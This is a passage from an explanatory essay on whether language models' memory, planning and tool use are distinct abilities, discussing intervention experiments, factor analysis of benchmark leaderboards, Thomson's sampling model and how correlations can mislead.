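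The file condition needs an extra control because it includes a search. Researchers should also paste the correct note into the prompt, to separate failures of search or note-taking from failures to use the note. Jiang and colleagues used a similar method when they corrected one stage at a time.

The researchers also need to match how well the copies recall the facts before comparing them. If the trained copy recalls 50% of the allergies and the copy with the prompt recalls 100%, the second will do better on the marzipan questions for that reason alone. The researchers could train the first copy for longer, or compare only facts that every copy can recall directly. The model must also be able to answer some of the questions. *Harness the Memory* (2026) tried several memory stores with a small Qwen model on MemoryArena's travel tasks. Even with partial credit, every score was between 2.6%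 and 4.0%, so the test couldn't distinguish the stores.

Several studies have run parts of this design. Lampinen and colleagues compared facts stored in a model's weights with the same facts given in the prompt. Tan and colleagues ran seven memory mechanisms on one base model. Orogat and colleagues also kept the model fixed, and found that overall memory scores ranged from 6.1% to 23.8% depending on the memory architecture, so a "memory" score can depend heavily on something other than the model.

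The removal tests would mostly confirm how the researchers had built each system. Emptying the file should hurt the copy that relies on it, and finding this would not show that there are three abilities. The more interesting results would come from changes aimed at a step that the systems might share:

| Change | If only reading the prompt is shared | If applying a fact is shared by all three |
|---|---|---|
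| Improve the search of the notes | Helps the file copy only | Helps the file copy only |
| Train the model to prefer corrections in its prompt | Helps with the prompt and the file | Helps with the prompt and the file, and perhaps the weights |
| Train the model to draw conclusions from facts in its prompt | Helps with the prompt and the file | Helps with all three |

The last row describes the most direct test. Researchers would train the model on conclusions about other subjects, such as which tools fit which machines, and then ask about marzipan. If its answers improved when the fact was in the prompt and when it was in the file, but not when it was in the weights, the result would support a narrower label, such as "using facts in the prompt". If they improved in all three cases, that would be evidence of an ability that doesn't depend on where the fact is stored.

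## What correlations between benchmark scores show

Swapping a model's stores to see the effect takes a new experiment for every model, but leaderboards already publish hundreds of models' scores on the same tests. If models that do well on one memory test usually do well on other memory tests, but not especially well on planning tests, that would be some evidence that memory is a separate ability.

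Factor analysis, the standard way to look for such patterns, grew out of intelligence testing. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability contributes to performance on all of them. This general ability is an example of a factor, a statistical variable inferred from how scores on several tests rise and fall together.

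### From a table of scores to a factor

Suppose five models each take one memory test, one planning test and one test of tool use, with these invented results:

| | Memory | Planning | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Model 3 | 60 | 50 | 80 |
| Model 4 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Model 5 | 80 | 60 | 90 |

The memory scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the planning scores and 0.8 with the tool-use scores, and planning and tool use have a correlation of 0.7. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) Factor analysis treats each score as the sum of two parts, after putting all the tests on the same scale:

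score = loading × factor + part specific to the test

If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.96 for memory and 0.84 for each of the other two fit the table, since 0.96 × 0.84 is about 0.8 and 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in a test's scores that the factor accounts for, about 90% for memory and 70% for planning. The good fit is little evidence for the factor, because you can usually find three loadings to match three correlations, so real studies need many more tests.

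To decide how many factors to keep, researchers usually start with principal components. These are weighted sums of the scores, and each accounts for as much as possible of the variation the previous ones left. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variation it accounts for, where each test contributes one unit. In the invented table the eigenvalues are 2.53, 0.30 and 0.17, so the first component accounts for 84% of the variation in the three tests.

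Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, since a component below 1 explains less variance than a single test. But in a small table some columns correlate by chance, which pushes the first few eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis corrects for this by generating many tables of random numbers of the same size. It keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is higher than the corresponding one in 95% of the random tables.

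### One factor, but better predictions from several

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed the July 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The data covered twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations, where one model can appear several times with different reasoning settings. The main analyses used only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and banking tasks, and Zhu asked whether they measure anything that the other eight do not.

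Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of 12, which accounts for 79% of the variation. The second was 0.91, below the 1.57 that parallel analysis required, which left one factor. By this standard, the work-like benchmarks don't have a factor of their own.

Zhu then hid each of the four work-like benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, using either a model's average on those eleven or three factors. With ridge regression, a linear method that keeps the predictors' weights small, the average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 81%. The gain is small but probably not due to chance. With two methods built from decision trees, the three factors did worse than the average on all four benchmarks. But the tree methods made larger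 errors overall, so the linear result deserves more weight.

An analysis can keep only one factor even when several predict scores better, because a weak second dimension can improve predictions without being distinguishable from chance in a table with 96 rows. The improvement also appeared for seven of the eight other benchmarks, so it isn't evidence that work-like tasks are special. It may not reflect additional abilities either. A plain average weights every test equally, whereas three factors let the method rely more on the tests most relevant to the one being predicted, which could help even if there were only one ability.

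### Why other studies keep five factors, or eight

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. They took those scores from Artificial Analysis too, so their result is not independent confirmation.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) applied parallel analysis to 4,395 models and kept five factors, although all 19 tests were parts of a single benchmark. Chance correlations are tiny with thousands of models, so parallel analysis can keep a factor that would be too weak to distinguish from chance with only 96 models.

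In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) kept eight factors, which they call skills, though they don't claim that eight is the one correct number. When they removed 30% of the models at random, the same eight factors came back almost unchanged, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual models. However, the factors also reflect a choice of rotation, which replaces a set of factors with mixtures of them that fit the correlations equally well. Maimon and colleagues required their factors to be uncorrelated. Zhu explains that this spreads a strong general factor over several factors, so that none of them can represent it.

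| | Models | Tests | Rule for keeping factors | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule, and enough factors to cover 85% of the variance | 8 |

The number of factors therefore depends partly on how the study was designed. It tends to rise with the number of models and the variety of tests, and a looser rule for which factors to keep raises it further.

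The eight skills also group tests differently from familiar labels. MNLI and QNLI both test whether one text follows from another, but they fell under different factors. A summarising test and a mathematics test shared a factor, perhaps because both reward exactness.

### Release date, model size and training data

A strong general factor could arise simply because newer models are better at everything. If two scores were otherwise unrelated but release date accounted for half of the variation in each, they would still have a correlation of 0.5. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor.

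To correct for this, Zhu subtracted the part of each score predicted by a steady trend over time. The largest of three factors accounted for 75% of the variance shared by the tests before the correction and 60% after it. This drop is very uncertain with only 96 configurations, and the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33.

Kearns similarly removed the effect of model size, measured by the number of weights. This lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48, and parallel analysis then kept six factors instead of five. Kearns concludes that the general factor in earlier studies is best explained as a stand-in for size. That conclusion seems too strong, because a correlation of 0.48 is still substantial.

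Kearns's other evidence is a statistical model that includes size explicitly. In this model, two large factors account for 41% and 36% of the shared variance, whereas a single factor had accounted for 72% before. But the model also uses scores converted to a scale that stretches differences near the top and bottom. Converting the scores without adding size gave 41% and 37%, so adding size can't explain the split. In Zhu's data, a similar conversion had the opposite effect and raised the largest factor's share from 75% to 92%. Kearns also warns that the analysis is observational and doesn't justify causal claims.

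Shared training data is harder to correct for. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers tune them with known benchmarks in mind. A developer with better data and more computing power is likely to improve long-document reading and tool calls at the same time, even if the model uses unrelated mechanisms for the two. Subtracting a time trend leaves much of the resulting correlation, because developers who release models in the same month differ in their resources. It can also remove real progress.

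### A general factor that may be weakening

Krakauer reports that the general factor peaked and then declined. He collected published scores for 39 models and divided them by release date. For each period he calculated how much of the variation the first component covered on four tests of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and coding:

| Release period | Models with all four scores | First component |
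|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that developers at first all built ever larger models and later began to specialise. The last row can't support this because it covers only four models, and with so few, even four unrelated tests would give a first component that covers about 60% of the variation on average. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible for this period, and where he could apply it, it never retained a second factor. His better evidence is that the first component's share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods when he added a science test, though each figure comes from just seven models.

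Krakauer also sees signs of trade-offs between abilities in the scores of 19 models on five tests. When he removed the first component from the scores, seven of the ten correlations between tests became negative, and the average was −0.24. Removing this component would produce a similar average even without trade-offs. The component weights the five tests almost equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average from its scores. Each model's five remainders then add up to about zero, and if the remainders vary by the same amount on every test, the average correlation between tests must be about −0.25.

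Krakauer also found that adding DeepSeek V3 to the data shifted the weights of the tests in the first component. He takes this as a sign that models had begun to leave procedural work to tools. A shift that depends so much on one model is weak evidence of a general change. He notes that these benchmarks test models without tools, so the scores can't show which work the models would have left to tools.

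### Strong correlations without a general ability

Even a strong general factor that survived every correction would not be evidence of a common mechanism. According to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009), Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman, had realised this by 1914. The First World War delayed publication of his argument, *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, until 1916.

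In Thomson's sampling model, performance depends on many small elements. For a language model, these might include knowing particular facts, keeping to an answer format or closing brackets correctly. Suppose there are *N* independent elements, so a model that is good at one is no more likely to be good at another. Each of twelve tests draws on a random half of them, and a model's score on a test is the sum of its strengths on that test's elements.

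Any element in one test has a one-in-two chance of being in another, so two tests share about *N*/4 of the *N*/2 elements that each one uses. Their expected correlation is the shared fraction:

(*N*/4) / (*N*/2) = 0.5

If every pair of twelve tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 11 × 0.5 = 6.5, so the first component accounts for 6.5/12, or 54%, of the variation. The other eleven eigenvalues are 0.5 each, so both Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis would keep only one factor, with a loading of about 0.71 on every test.

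The models in this example have no general ability. If there were 10,000 elements, only two or three would be common to all twelve tests. The result still looks like a general ability because 54% is within the range for human intelligence tests, where the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*.

Thomson's model can also produce the higher figures found for AI. It gives the 79% in Zhu's data if each test draws on a random 78% of the elements. That is plausible, since nearly all the benchmarks require an AI system to understand written instructions and answer in the right form. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that, on Thomson's view, the correlations would disappear if each test measured only what its makers intended, but that such pure tests appear impossible to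 make.

*A Gaggle of g's* objects that if any element can contribute to any test, each element is already a small piece of general ability. One could define general ability this way, but it would be a total of unrelated parts. A total can be a useful summary of how good a model is without being something a researcher could find inside the network or an engineer could repair.

Correlations can't settle whether a general ability exists, because a single factor with loadings of 0.71 predicts the same table as Thomson's elements do. An intervention could settle it, because improving a general ability should raise all twelve scores, whereas improving one of Thomson's elements would raise only about half of them. Suppressing the "rabbit" features in Claude was this kind of intervention, since it changed one part of a model and showed which words depended on it.

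### A common mechanism with weak correlations

Conversely, a weak correlation between scores doesn't show that they come from different mechanisms. Suppose an assistant has to search its notes in exactly the same way in two tests, then work out a travel budget in one and describe a photograph in the other. If the search accounts for a quarter of the variance in each score and the rest is unrelated, the scores correlate at only 0.25.

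In a test by Haznitrama and colleagues, GPT-5's score for "working memory" depended heavily on how well it handled pictures. They adapted a test of spatial working memory in which a person opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must remember which boxes are empty. In their version, the prompt includes a record of all the model's earlier moves, so the model has to use this information but doesn't have to retain it. GPT-5 scored 0.63 when the boxes were shown as a picture, and 0.99 when the researchers added text that contained no new information.

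The hard text version of this test had a correlation of 0.43 with a test of answering questions from long passages. The comparison included only ten models, so the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. That range is too wide to establish whether the two tests measure partly different abilities.

Correlations also shrink when the models become more alike. Suppose four tests all measure one ability, plus random error, and each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.8. If a later group of models differs half as much in this ability and the random error stays the same, the correlations drop to 0.5 and the first component's share of the variance drops from 85% to 63%, although the tests still measure the same single ability. Krakauer's figures could have fallen for this reason.

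A ceiling has a similar effect. If every model scores between 98 and 100% on a needle test, most of the differences are luck, so the scores will correlate only weakly with anything else. Krakauer estimates that the best scores on his general knowledge test level off at about 94%, and notes that a test near its ceiling is useless for factor analysis.

A mechanism can be essential to every test and still have no effect on the correlations between scores. Factor analysis uses only the differences between models. Transformers all use attention to retrieve information from the prompt, but if they all did this equally well, retrieval would not help explain why one model scores higher than another.

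### Memory, planning and tool use on a leaderboard

None of these studies were designed to test whether memory, planning and tool use are separate abilities, and their tests are poorly suited to the question. Several of Zhu's twelve benchmarks involve tools, but only one is mainly about using long documents, and none is specifically about planning. A factor represents what several tests have in common, so if the long-document benchmark measured a distinct memory ability, factor analysis would treat that ability as specific to that test. The single factor in Zhu's data is therefore not evidence that memory is part of a general ability.

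By contrast, Maimon and colleagues included at least eight tests that involved answering questions from documents or summarising them, and these tests formed a separate factor. The factor may reflect a separate ability to use text in the prompt, or it may reflect the scoring, because the researchers had one model grade the written answers. In either case, whether an ability shows up as a separate factor depends partly on how many tests of it the researchers include.

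Zhu also reports what happens with three factors, after correcting for release date. These are the loadings of seven of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it involves | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | Completing tasks at a command line | 1.01 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| τ³-Banking | Banking tasks with several steps | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| τ²-Bench | Using tools while talking to a customer | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
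| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with a penalty for false answers | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning about long documents | 0.34 | 0.67 | −0.12 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| IFBench | Following instructions exactly | −0.13 | 0.86 | 0.02 |

Loadings can exceed 1 here because the factors are correlated. Zhu describes the first factor as agentic, meaning it concerns carrying out tasks. All three benchmarks that require a model to act load on it, but a test of factual knowledge loads on it more strongly than two of them do. The long-document benchmark is grouped with science questions and instruction following. These groups don't match the capability labels well. They are also tentative, because no rule supported keeping three factors, and the loading of τ²-Bench could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.78.

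Desai and colleagues compared rankings for labels such as reasoning and knowledge. A better study would make the same comparison for memory, planning and tool use, with several tests of each. The tests for each label would need different formats, and the models would need similar release dates and the same scaffold.

Even a clear memory factor would not show that one mechanism produces the scores. Developers who improve how their models store facts in weights may also give them longer contexts and better note-taking. Scores on tests of all three would then rise together and form one factor, although the mechanisms differ. Someone choosing a model could reasonably use such a factor to predict its score on a memory test it hasn't taken. But an engineer couldn't use it to predict whether improving how an assistant searches its notes would also help it recall facts from its weights.
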